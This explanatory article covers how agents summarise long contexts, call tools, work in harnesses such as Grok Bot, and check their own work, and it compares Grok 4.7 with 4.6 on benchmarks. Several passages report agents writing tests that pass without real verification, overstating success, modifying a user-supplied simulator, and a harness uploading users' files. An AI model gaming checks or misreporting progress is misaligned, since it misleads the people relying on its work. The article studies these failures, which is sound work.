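Cassano and Rush compared these summaries with ones written to instructions that were thousands of tokens long and listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to preserve. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the others, and shortening the text caused half as many errors. In the tests, the model summarised at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, far below the limits of Grok 4.7's context windows. A model with a larger window would summarise less often, so the overall gain would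 probably be smaller.

In their longest example, an early version of Composer had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It worked for 170 turns and, by their account, solved the task. At one point it summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. In the summary, it listed the user's goal, the files it had created, the errors it had fixed and the main remaining problem, which was that the game had not yet produced a picture. It also wrote that it had changed the simulator supplied by the user, and that one of the changes "can hide bugs".

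Without those few words, the model would have no reason to doubt a clean result from the altered simulator for the rest of the run, because the text explaining the change would be gone. A false statement in a summary would be worse, since the model would treat it as fact and no longer have the evidence against it. An agent with access to the files can often recover by checking them again, but only if it suspects an error.

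Neither company has said whether Grok 4.7 learned to summarise this way. Their claim that it manages longer context better could refer to such training, better use of a full window or both. Running the same long tasks with the standard and the long window would help distinguish these explanations. If the model did equally well with both, its summaries would be keeping most of what it needs.

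## Using tools

Tool calls let an agent look things up during a task instead of relying only on what it learned in training. The agent can also decide which actions to take as it works, whereas a fixed script carries out only the actions a programmer chose in advance.

Suppose the owner of the shop asks how many customers it charged twice last week. A model working from memory doesn't have that information and may invent a plausible number. A script could run the same database query every Monday, but it would count only the kinds of double charge that its programmer had thought of. An agent with access to the database can write a query, notice that the result includes refunds and rewrite the query to exclude them. But the agent may write a different query each week, which makes its mistakes harder to track down than the script's.

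### One tool call in detail

The company's developer documentation also uses its other names, xAI and SpaceXSI. xAI's *Function Calling*, a guide with examples for Grok 4.7, explains how developers can add tools of their own. The shop's developer might define this one:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "find_charges",
  "description": "List one customer's card charges on one day",
  "parameters": {
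    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "date"]
  }
}
```

A call then works as follows.

1. The developer's program, which is the harness here, sends the definition to the API along with the owner's question. The model receives the name, description and parameters, but not the code that searches the database.
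2. The model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter, such as customer C-1042 and 2026-09-03. The request also carries an identifier.
3. The API passes the request to the developer's program and waits. The program looks up the function with that name and runs it.
4. The program returns the result with the same identifier. In this case, the result lists two charges of $40, eleven seconds apart.
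5. The model either calls another tool or answers the question.

The description is optional, but without it the model has to infer the tool's purpose from its name and parameters, and `find_charges` could just as well look up delivery charges. The API also turns the parameter definitions into a grammar, a set of rules for what a request may contain. These rules can typically stop a model from leaving out the date, but not from entering the wrong customer.

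If a tool's parameter definition has an invalid form, the API rejects the request before the model runs, and the developer has to fix the definition. If the model asks for a tool that does not exist, xAI's sample program returns "Unknown function" as the result, so the model can read the message and try again. The sample handles no other failures. If the database were down, the program would probably crash and end the agent's run, unless the developer had added code to catch the error and report it to the model.

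Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, according to ZenML's *Engineering and optimizing an agent harness for production AI coding assistants*. The causes include invalid values from the model, an environment that contradicts what the model had read, outages at outside providers, and cancellations by users. Cursor treats any error it cannot classify as a bug in the harness.

A tool failure can do more damage when it looks like a valid result. If `find_charges` returns an empty list instead of an error whenever the database is down, the model will probably conclude that the customer paid nothing, and it may base the rest of its work on that conclusion.

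### Tools and settings for developers

SpaceXAI also supplies tools that run on its own servers, so developers do not have to run the calls themselves. SpaceXAI's *Overview* lists web search, X post search, a code interpreter, image generation and search of documents the developer has uploaded. Developers pay for each use of these tools as well as for tokens.

By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. A developer can instead forbid calls, require at least one, or require a particular tool. Requiring a particular tool brings the agent closer to a fixed script, because the model then chooses only the tool's arguments.

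The model can request several tool calls in one step, for example to look up ten customers. Cursor's average of 110 steps per task may therefore include more than 110 tool calls.

A request can include up to 1,000 tools, but their definitions take up space in the context window. At 150 tokens each, 1,000 definitions would use 150,000 tokens, more than half of Cursor's standard window.

Developers can also limit how long the model works. One of xAI's sample programs for Grok 4.7 stops after five steps, so anyone who copies it without raising that limit will get a very short run.

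### Cursor, Grok Build and Grok Bot

SpaceXAI's own products come with tools already set up. The table describes Grok Build as it was when Grok 4.7 came out, when it was a separate terminal tool.

| Harness | Where the model works | What it can do | How a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A code editor | Research a codebase, edit several files, run tests | Review the changes |
| Grok Build | A terminal | Search and edit code, run commands, search the web, start other agents | Approve a plan before the first edit |
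| Grok Bot | A cloud computer with a browser, files and a terminal | Use websites and connected apps such as Gmail and Slack, write documents, message other agents | Approve sensitive actions, take over steps that require a human |

xAI's *Bring Grok to your computer*, the product page for Grok Build, describes how the main agent hands parts of a large task to subagents. Each subagent has its own context window, which can help on long tasks. A subagent could read 100,000 tokens of server logs and return one paragraph, and the main agent would have to keep only the paragraph in its own context.

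A harness can also act without a tool call from the model. In July, users discovered that Grok Build could upload the entire directory they ran it in to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that the upload included a password manager's database. Willison (2026) writes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that the company disabled the feature and published the harness's code, which runs to 844,530 lines.

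Grok Bot gives the model the widest range of actions. Each agent, which the company calls a Bot, has a job and a memory of earlier work. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its files and logins. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* recommends connecting an app where possible, because that is more reliable than having a Bot click through a website.

Mistakes in Grok Bot can be harder to reverse than mistakes in code, since a programmer can usually discard a bad edit but nobody can reliably take back an email. Cursor warns that stopping a Bot does not undo what it has already done. Users can require approval for particular actions, and a feature called Auto Review can screen actions automatically. But Auto Review relies on a model, and xAI advises users not to treat it as a substitute for explicit limits.

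### Whether the agents check one another

SpaceXAI's own pages only partly support Deutscher's report that Grok Bot can split work among agents that verify each other's output. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) confirms the division of work, describing Bots that work in parallel, message each other and pass tasks along, often with one Bot managing the rest. In one example, an engineering Bot reproduces a bug, files a report and hands the repair to a debugging Bot. The announcement does not mention Bots verifying each other's work.

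The evidence for verification comes from later documentation. In an example in xAI's *Grok Bot*, updated in November, one Bot collects the week's numbers, a second writes a campaign from them, and a third compares the campaign with a spreadsheet and a brand document. Cursor's manual includes a message that a user can send to assign the research, writing and review to different Bots.

Deutscher was therefore right that the agents can check each other, but the company does not promise that they will do so unless the user asks. Bots can decide among themselves who responds in a group chat, so one might start reviewing unprompted. The division of work is not new in Grok 4.7, since Grok Bot launched with it in August. Grok Build comes closer to Deutscher's description, because its main agent delegates work on its own and its subagents can include reviewers.

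### Training a model for a particular harness

SpaceXAI's only claim about tool use in Grok 4.7 is that it trained the model to "natively understand" the Grok Bot harness. The basic mechanism predates both Grok 4.6 and 4.7. An earlier version of xAI's *Function Calling*, with examples for Grok 4.20, describes the same procedure with a limit of 200 tools. If Grok 4.7 uses tools better than Grok 4.6, it must be because it chooses them better, fills in their input values more accurately or makes better use of the results.

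The company does not define "natively understand". Any capable model can read a harness's instructions and tool descriptions at the start of a task. The phrase probably means that the model also practised in the harness during reinforcement learning. In Grok Bot, such practice could teach the model to use a connected app when one is available, to continue from a file that another Bot saved, or to ask before it sends a message.

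Willison found that Grok Build contained tools ported from the coding agents OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Codex's `apply_patch` edits files using a list of changes in a special format, while OpenCode's `edit` replaces one piece of text with another. Both can make the same change, but a model that has practised mostly with one will probably make more formatting mistakes with the other.

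Harness training also predates Grok 4.7, since the sample runs used to train Grok 4.6 came from several harnesses. Grok 4.7 adds Grok Bot. SpaceXAI did not list Grok Bot among the places where Grok 4.6 was available, although it had launched Grok Bot a day earlier.

Grok Bot is a sensible place to practise conversation and office work, the two areas the company said had improved. Users send new instructions while a Bot is working, give it the same job every week and expect it to remember their preferences. Coding tasks offer less practice with these demands. However, habits learned in one harness may not suit another. A model used to Grok Bot stopping risky actions for approval might take the same actions in a harness that doesn't stop them. Neither company has said whether it tested for this.

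Grok Bot may use a model other than Grok 4.7. According to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, it picks a model for each task, sometimes one from another company, and does not show which it used. The page mentions Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as one possibility. Users therefore cannot compare Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 on the same job to see whether the training helped. They also cannot tell whether a reviewing Bot runs on the same model as the Bot whose work it checks.

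### The tools in a legal benchmark

The Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, one of the seven tests in the launch table, shows how a small set of tools can support long professional tasks. The agent works through a client's files and produces a document that a lawyer could review. The Grok 4.6 card lists six tools:

- **Read File**, **Edit File** and **Write File** open, change and create files.
- **Glob** finds files by name, such as every file ending in ".docx".
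- **Grep** searches for words inside files.
- **Bash** runs commands on the computer.

The agent also has three skills, for Word documents, PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets. A skill is a set of reusable instructions for a kind of task. It can explain how to use the agent's tools well, but it does not let the agent do anything that those tools cannot do.

Suppose a client is buying a company and wants to know which of the company's contracts the other party could end after the sale. The agent could use Glob to list the contracts and Grep to search them for "change of control", the usual name for such a clause. If the contracts are Word files, the search will probably find nothing, because Word compresses the text. An agent that trusts the empty result would report that the contracts are safe. A better agent would use Bash to extract the text, then read the contracts in full,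 because some may give the same right in different words.

In principle, Bash alone can do the work of the other five tools, so the number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. The benchmark also blocks internet access, which is a more important limit. The agent can check facts against the client's files, but if those files do not include a relevant statute or court decision, it has to rely on memory, where a lawyer would normally look it up. None of the tools can confirm a legal conclusion the way a test can confirm a repair to code.

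### Separating the model from the harness

A benchmark score measures a model and a harness together, so a higher score does not necessarily come from a better model. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes a coding agent as the model plus everything built around it. Cursor, which has a commercial interest in saying that harnesses matter, reports in *Continually improving agent harness* that it spends weeks fitting its harness to a model, until the same model becomes "noticeably faster, smarter, and more efficient".

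The Grok 4.6 card names at least eight harnesses. Grok 4.6 ran in Cursor's harness on CursorBench, in Grok Build on SWE-Marathon and in mini-swe-agent on DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis, Databricks and Vals AI ran their tests in their own harnesses. Mercor used its own harness for APEX-Agents, a test of professional office work, and Terminus-2 for APEX-SWE, a programming test. On several tests, including SWE-Marathon and the electrical engineering benchmark EEBench, Grok 4.6 ran in Grok Build while competing models ran in their own makers' harnesses. A score gap on those tests could come from either the model or the harness.

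Using the same harness for every model removes that problem, but the harness may still suit some models better than others. Vals AI gave every model the same six tools on the legal benchmark. Their names closely match those of OpenCode tools that Willison found in Grok Build, so Grok 4.6 may have been trained with similar tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained more with Codex's tools. This might help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2.5% on the legal benchmark while Grok 4.6 scored 15.8%, even though their scores were almost equal on APEX-Agents, which also includes legal work. The evidence is weak, though, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and grading.

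SpaceXAI could reply that people also use a model and a harness together. Someone choosing between Grok Build and a competitor's coding agent wants to know which product works better, and testing each model in its own maker's harness shows that. This argument applies less to developers who call Grok 4.7 from their own software, since they do not get SpaceXAI's harness. It also depends on the harness staying the same. If AlternativeTo is right that the terminal tool now runs on Cursor's harness, the older Grok Build scores are for a combination that users no longer get.

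SpaceXAI would ideally have tested Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 in the same version of the same harness, but it does not name the harnesses in its launch announcement for Grok 4.7. The EEBench score it reports there for Grok 4.6, 53.0%, is identical to the one in the August card, so the company probably reused the old result. If it tested Grok 4.7 in a newer version of Grok Build, part of the improvement could come from the harness.

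## Checking progress and reviewing the result

An agent can check its work during a task (a progress check) or once it believes it has finished (a final review). Each tends to catch mistakes that the other misses. An agent that builds a budget on last year's prices needs to find out before every later sheet depends on them. A contradiction between the opening and closing pages of a report only shows up when someone reads the finished text.

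Three other kinds of check are easy to confuse with these two.

| Check | Who judges | When | What a bad verdict can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress check | The agent | During the task | The next step or the plan |
| Final review | The agent | Before delivery | The result |
| User's review | A person | Usually after delivery | Whether anyone uses the result |
| Grading in training | Usually a program that has the right answer | After a practice attempt | The model's parameters |
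| Second model's review | A different model | During the task or after it | Whatever the harness allows |

Grading in training needs the most care, because developers can use it to teach self-checking. The grader usually has information the agent will lack on a real task, such as the right answer or a hidden set of tests. A model can therefore learn under an excellent grader and still have only its own judgement to rely on afterwards. A second model's review helps most when the two models have different weaknesses. Review by a second agent that also runs on Grok 4.7 is closer to self-checking.

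### Where the verdict comes from

A check compares what the work does with what it should do. When an agent runs a test, the output shows what the code does, regardless of the agent's own assessment, but whoever wrote the test decided what the code should do. A check is fully external only if both the actual result and the expected result come from outside the model.

Suppose an agent repairs the shop's price function, and a programmer has already written a good set of tests for it. Both parts are external here, so the agent doesn't have to judge for itself whether the tested prices are right. It still decides when to run the tests and how to respond to a failure. The tests can miss cases, as they did with the price "1.200,50". They will often miss the behaviour the agent is adding, because tests written before a request mostly cover the old behaviour.

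Suppose the owner asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100, and the shop has no tests for discounts. The agent misreads "over $100" as including orders of exactly $100. It writes code that discounts a $100 order, then writes a test that expects a price of $90, and the test passes. The check is partly external, because the computer ran the code. But the agent supplied the expected price, so the test repeats the agent's misreading. The test could still have caught a crash or an arithmetic error.

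An agent can't test a legal memo by running it. In the earlier example, a client wanted to know which contracts the other party could end after a sale. The agent can use external checks to confirm that every quotation appears in the contract it cites and that the memo covers every file. But whether a clause gives the right to end the contract is a legal judgement, which the agent can check only by going over its own reasoning again.

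The Harvey legal benchmark gives some idea of how often the model's checking falls short. SpaceXAI says in the Grok 4.6 card that documents are graded against experts' lists of criteria and must meet every criterion to pass. Grok 4.7 scored 19.6%. If that figure is the share of documents that passed, about four in five still missed at least one criterion after whatever checking the model did.

### When a second look can help

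In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place.

One possible reason is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but multiplying 89 by 97 takes a moment. Similarly, an agent may struggle to draw up a delivery schedule that suits forty customers but easily confirm that a finished schedule has no clashes.

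A check can also give the model information it didn't have when it wrote the draft, such as test output, the wording of a contract or an image of the finished web page.

If neither applies, the model is checking its answer with the same knowledge it used to produce it. Rereading may still catch a slip, such as a dropped minus sign, because the model probably wouldn't make the same slip twice, but it is much less likely to correct a mistaken belief.

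A review can also do harm, because the model may "correct" work that was right. If a draft is right with probability p, the share of work that the agent delivers right is

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr

where:

- d is the share of wrong drafts that the review catches
- r is the share of those that the agent then repairs
- f is the share of right drafts that the review wrongly flags
- b is the share of those that the agent then spoils.

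As an illustration with invented figures, let p = 0.46, d = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.05 and b = 0.2. A review then raises the share of work that is right from 46% to about 62%. If the review catches a tenth of the wrong drafts (d = 0.1), the share reaches only about 48%.

If a stronger model gets 95% of its drafts right, that weak review would lower the share to about 94.3%, because there are few wrong drafts to repair and many right ones to spoil. Before counting the cost of running it, a review is worth having only if (1 − p)dr is larger than pfb.

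Progress checks affect the error rate per step. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a 1% error rate completed 110 steps without a mistake about 33% of the time. If its progress checks caught and repaired half of the errors immediately, the error rate would fall to 0.5% and the chance of success would rise to about 58%. But if the checks also spoiled one good step in 200, the error rate would return to about 1%, cancelling the gain.

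The gains from the two kinds of check can add up. Adding the stronger review to the end of that improved run would raise the chance of success from 58% to about 70%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors that get past a model's progress checks are likely to be ones it has trouble detecting.

### What researchers found in 2023

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of the time, along with two others. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds and without outside feedback. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. It had eight fewer right answers after the first round, so it must have replaced at least eight of its original 191 right answers with wrong ones.

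In another version of the experiment, the researchers used the answer key to stop the reviews as soon as an answer was right, which sets d to 1 and f to 0 in the formula. GPT-4 then reached 97.5% by repairing four of its nine wrong answers. It could fix many of its mistakes once the researchers had identified them with the answer key, but it could not reliably identify them itself. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reached the same conclusion about models that were told where the error was.

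Some apparent successes of self-correction had other causes. Earlier researchers reported that self-correction raised the score on one writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, but their review instructions described the task more fully than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

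A review should also be compared with other uses of the same computing time. Huang and colleagues had three copies of a model debate their answers to the maths problems, using nine responses per problem, and 83.0% of the final answers were correct. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

These models are three years old and predate the long reinforcement learning runs that companies use to train agents today, so their results are weak evidence of how well Grok 4.7 checks its work. But the gap between finding mistakes and repairing them is still useful for understanding the newer research.

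### Progress checks in newer models

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured progress checks and final reviews separately on 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it, so its estimates reflect the model's judgement without test results.

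The researchers asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. The models generally became more doubtful as they worked. Between the first estimate and the last, the average fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Opus 4.5. But the drop was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an agent that acted on these doubts would abandon successful runs almost as readily as failing ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its later estimates were somewhat better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

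In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on household tasks in a simulator. The simulator sometimes made an action fail, or undid something the model had already achieved, without giving an error message. The next image usually showed what had happened, but the models still often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed setbacks. In the later stages, they overestimated their current progress more, even though their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate.

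Putting a key on a table is very different from repairing software, so this is only indirect evidence about coding agents. But they can also wrongly assume that an action worked because they took it. A progress check avoids this mistake if it reopens the file or reruns the test rather than only reviewing the list of past actions.

### Reviews of finished work

After the work was done, all three models Kaddour tested greatly overestimated their success rates. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, but only 35% of its patches (sets of code changes) were correct. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against an actual 22%, and Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

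The reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones. Given a random good patch and a random bad one, the models would have rated the good one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a larger problem than overconfidence, which alone would be easy to correct by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

When the reviewer was asked to look for bugs, the share of failed patches it gave at least a 70% chance of being right fell from 72% to 45%. One failed patch added a missing field to a search request. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still drop the field from the answer, and gave it 25%.

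These more critical reviews cost 52 cents per task instead of 23. In these reviews, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, which in practice would raise d and f together. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, as a useful review should, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

Using a different company's model does not guarantee an independent assessment either. When the three models predicted the outcome before the work began, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

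Letting the reviewer run code did not improve results in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model than Grok 4.7, on 500 programming tasks. A single attempt at each task solved 37.8%. When the agent then audited its work up to three times, with permission to run tests and revise, it solved 36.8%. About four in five audits changed no code. Making fresh attempts instead solved 44.2% and took fewer steps overall.

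A stricter standard of evidence helped. The researchers ran the agent's own test twice, once with the repair and once without it. They gave no credit to a test that passed both times, because it doesn't show whether the repair works. A search through several possible repairs solved 52.8% of the tasks when it used this comparison to decide when to stop, and 47.4% without it. The comparison would not have caught the misread discount, because that test fails on the old code and passes on the new.

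A reviewer's confidence may be worth very little without any test. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read other agents' data analyses, including their code, and estimated how often a rerun with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated with the real frequencies at 0.34 when the data contained a genuine effect, but at only 0.18 when it did not, which is when a warning mattered most. A legal memo poses a similar problem, since lawyers can also make different reasonable choices and reach different conclusions.

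### Tests that agents write themselves

The most useful test for a repair is one that fails before the change and passes after it. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that these tests keep agents from submitting plausible but wrong patches. Such tests often don't exist when someone reports a bug, so the agent has to write its own.

Writing more tests doesn't necessarily lead to better work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on one set of 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files for 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files for 97.6%.

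Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, though not all the same ones. Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks when asked not to write new tests, but it read only about half as many tokens. The drop was small enough to be due to chance, but that doesn't prove Kimi's tests were useless, especially since the agents could still run existing tests.

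Many of the test files did little testing. They contained roughly three to nine times as many statements that print a value as statements that compare a value with the expected one. A printed value can be informative, but the agent has to judge whether the value is right.

Proper comparisons can still repeat the agent's mistakes, as in the discount example. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment with two older models. 229 patches from one model and 176 from the other passed AI-generated tests, but 22% and 33% of these, respectively, then failed a hidden evaluation.

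Agents can also write tests that avoid the real system. Programmers often replace part of a program with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. If the shop's agent tests its billing code against a mock payment service, the test can pass even though the real service would reject the request. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks. It suggests that mocks may be easier to generate but worse at checking how parts work together.

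Agents don't necessarily write worse tests than people. *Mutation testing* measures the quality of tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75% of the faults, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests written by people. This is good evidence that agents can write tests that detect faults, but not that they read the requirements correctly. The discount test would also catch many faults planted in the discount code, even though it expects the wrong price.

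In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a harder problem, which was to write programs for 222 tasks that could tell whether any proposed solution was right. They then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that they had already labelled right or wrong. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepting 67.4% of right ones. In the formula, its d is very high, but its f is also high, at about a third.

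The models could test their programs first, but they often chose tests that could not expose the fault. Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. In one programming task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that wrongly rejected repairs to certain files. The model tested it with a repair to a different file. The program accepted that repair, so the test appeared to succeed, and more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault.

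Kaddour's reviewers were too lenient, while these programs were too strict. This is probably because a reviewer has to find a reason to reject a plausible patch, whereas a program may reject any solution its author did not think to allow.

### Training a model to check its work

Practice at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model good at judging its own solutions. *FABSVer* (2026) notes that models often become overconfident after reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. One remedy is to reward accurate judgements as well.

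*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on maths problems, using Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each model earned rewards for solving problems, and the other for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. All the copies then judged solutions from another model.

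| Model size | Change after training to solve | Change after training to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +0.4 points | +16.7 points |
| 3 billion | −4.6 points | +5.9 points |
| 7 billion | +4.4 points | +5.0 points |

Training the models to judge solutions also made them better at solving problems. The largest one solved nearly as many problems as the copy trained to solve them, using about a quarter as many tokens. Better checking can therefore make a model write less, because it makes fewer pointless checks. The advantage of training to judge was small at 7 billion parameters, so it may not carry over to a model the size of Grok 4.7.

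Mohsin and colleagues trained an agent to write better tests for its own code. For each patch the agent wrote, their software created faulty variants, much as in mutation testing. The agent earned a reward for a correct patch and a smaller one for a test that caught the faulty variants. It lost points if its test approved a wrong patch or rejected a right one. The typical test contained no comparisons with an expected value before training and 11 afterwards.

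To measure the effect, the researchers had each version of the model judge the same patches. The share of wrong patches it rejected rose from 70.0% to 87.4%, and the share of correct patches it accepted rose from 68% to 80%. So d rose and f fell, which means the model wasn't just rejecting more of everything.

With these values in the earlier illustration (p = 0.46, r = 0.5 and b = 0.2), about 62% of the work would be correct when delivered before training, and 68% after. The researchers also measured the benefit directly by having the original model write patches and using the trained one only to check them. This raised the share of tasks solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

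The trained model still had trouble catching unfamiliar mistakes. It rejected 91% of faulty variants like those in its training but only 74% of wrong patches that other AI systems had written. The 74% figure is probably the better guide to how it would perform in real work.

### What "more carefully" would mean for Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.7 "checks its own work more carefully" most naturally means a higher d, so that the model catches more of its mistakes. In progress checks, fewer errors would then survive each step. But the experiments with agent-written tests suggest that more checking doesn't always catch more mistakes.

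Later in the launch announcement, SpaceXAI makes the stronger claim that the model is "better at verifying its own work". That should mean it is better at telling correct work from incorrect work, with a higher d and no increase in f. Neither this claim nor the earlier one covers r, the share of detected mistakes that the model can repair. A larger base model could well improve r, and could also raise p by producing better drafts.

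We can't separate these effects using the published scores. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 40.4% and Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%. Suppose 35% of Grok 4.6's drafts were right and r, f and b were the same as in the earlier illustration. Its review would then have to catch about 18% of wrong drafts to reach 40.4%. Grok 4.7 could reach 46.3% with equally good drafts if its review caught 36% of the wrong ones, or with an equally good review if 41.5% of its drafts were right.

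Grok 4.7's longer reinforcement learning on long tasks plausibly improved its checking somewhat, because a model that catches its mistakes should complete such tasks more often. Mohsin and colleagues' model rejected 73.0% of wrong patches before reinforcement learning, and 78.0% after training that rewarded only correct patches. That gain was about a third of what they got by rewarding good tests as well. SpaceXAI doesn't say whether it rewarded Grok 4.7 for accurate checks or only for good results.

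The higher reasoning effort used for most of the launch scores may not have improved Grok's checks. When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra from low to high effort, the quality of its checking programs hardly changed. The programs' score rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in another, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Grok may respond differently, since the study's main comparison of 19 models included no Grok models.

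SpaceXAI could test its claim by giving Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 the same set of correct and incorrect finished work, at the same reasoning effort and in the same harness. For each model, d would be the share of incorrect work it flagged, and f would be the share of correct work it flagged. Each model could then revise the work it had flagged, which would give r and b. The set should include mistakes from Grok 4.7's own runs, because those are the mistakes it has to catch in use.

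## Measured gains over Grok 4.6 and their cost

There is no direct test of self-checking, so the best available evidence is the scores of each model's finished work. The table gives the results from SpaceXAI's launch announcement and briefly describes each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Coding requests from real Cursor sessions | Correctness score | 46.3% | 40.4% |
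| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | Share solved on the first attempt | 71.0% | 65.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work in a terminal, such as software, science and security | Automated tests of the result | 38.0% | 20.3% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Spreadsheets, presentations and memos based on large sets of business files | Fixed criteria, plus comparison with other models' work | 1,657 | 1,546 |
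| GDPval | Professional documents from 44 occupations | Comparison with other models' work | 1,695 | 1,605 |
| EEBench | Circuits and other electronic hardware | Whether the design is physically correct and works | 64.0% | 53.0% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal documents based on a client's files | Experts' criteria, all of which a document must meet | 19.6% | 15.8% |
| HealthBench Professional | Replies to clinical questions | Fixed criteria, adjusted for the length of the reply | 56.7% | 48.5% |

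Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, describes CursorBench's tasks as ambiguous requests involving several files. Cursor runs the benchmark itself, on a model it helped to train. Outside organisations ran most of the other tests for Grok 4.6, including Datacurve, which ran DeepSWE, and Atopile, which ran EEBench.

AA-Briefcase and GDPval use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins. For a gap of D points, the expected win rate is

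1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The 111-point gap on AA-Briefcase therefore means Grok 4.7 would beat Grok 4.6 in about 65% of comparisons, and in about 63% on GDPval, where the gap is 90 points. Grok 4.7 is clearly better on both tests, but Grok 4.6 would still produce the better document about a third of the time.

The 65% is based on a rating that combines AI judges' preferences with the share of fixed criteria each submission meets. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, the testing company that created AA-Briefcase, describes how this works. The judges, none of which is a Grok model, compare the analysis and presentation in two models' submissions. The company then converts the criteria results into simulated matches and adds them to the judges' comparisons. Version 1.1 also allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse submission, so real judges would choose Grok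 4.7 slightly less often than the formula predicts.

Cursor's copy of the launch table lists Grok 4.7's Terminal-Bench score as 37.6%, not 38.0%. The difference hardly matters, because Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, so one extra success adds 0.5 points. The gain of 17.7 points over Grok 4.6 is much larger than chance would normally produce.

SpaceXAI also chose which results to advertise. Its card for Grok 4.6 includes eleven tests of coding and office work, but the launch announcement for Grok 4.7 repeats only six of them. The announcement omits SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, of which Grok 4.6 solved 31.9% and Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 50.0%. It also omits APEX-SWE (on which Grok 4.6 scored 56.4%), FrontierCode (61.3%), APEX-Agents (57.5%) and OfficeQA Pro (63.2%). Grok 4.7 may have improved on all five, but the average gain in the announcement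 could still be larger than the average across every test SpaceXAI ran.

### Unequal reasoning effort

In every comparison except DeepSWE, Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh effort and Grok 4.6 at high, so the advertised gains combine the effects of the new model and the higher effort setting.

In the launch announcement, Grok 4.7 scores 64.0% on EEBench and Grok 4.6 scores 53.0%, a gain of 11 points. But the August card also gives Grok 4.6's score at xhigh effort, which is 60.0%, so the gain at equal effort is only 4 points.

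This calculation assumes both results come from the same version of EEBench. The card specifies the "V1 core corpus", while the announcement names no version. However, the announcement's scores for Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol match the card's to the decimal, so SpaceXAI almost certainly used the same version.

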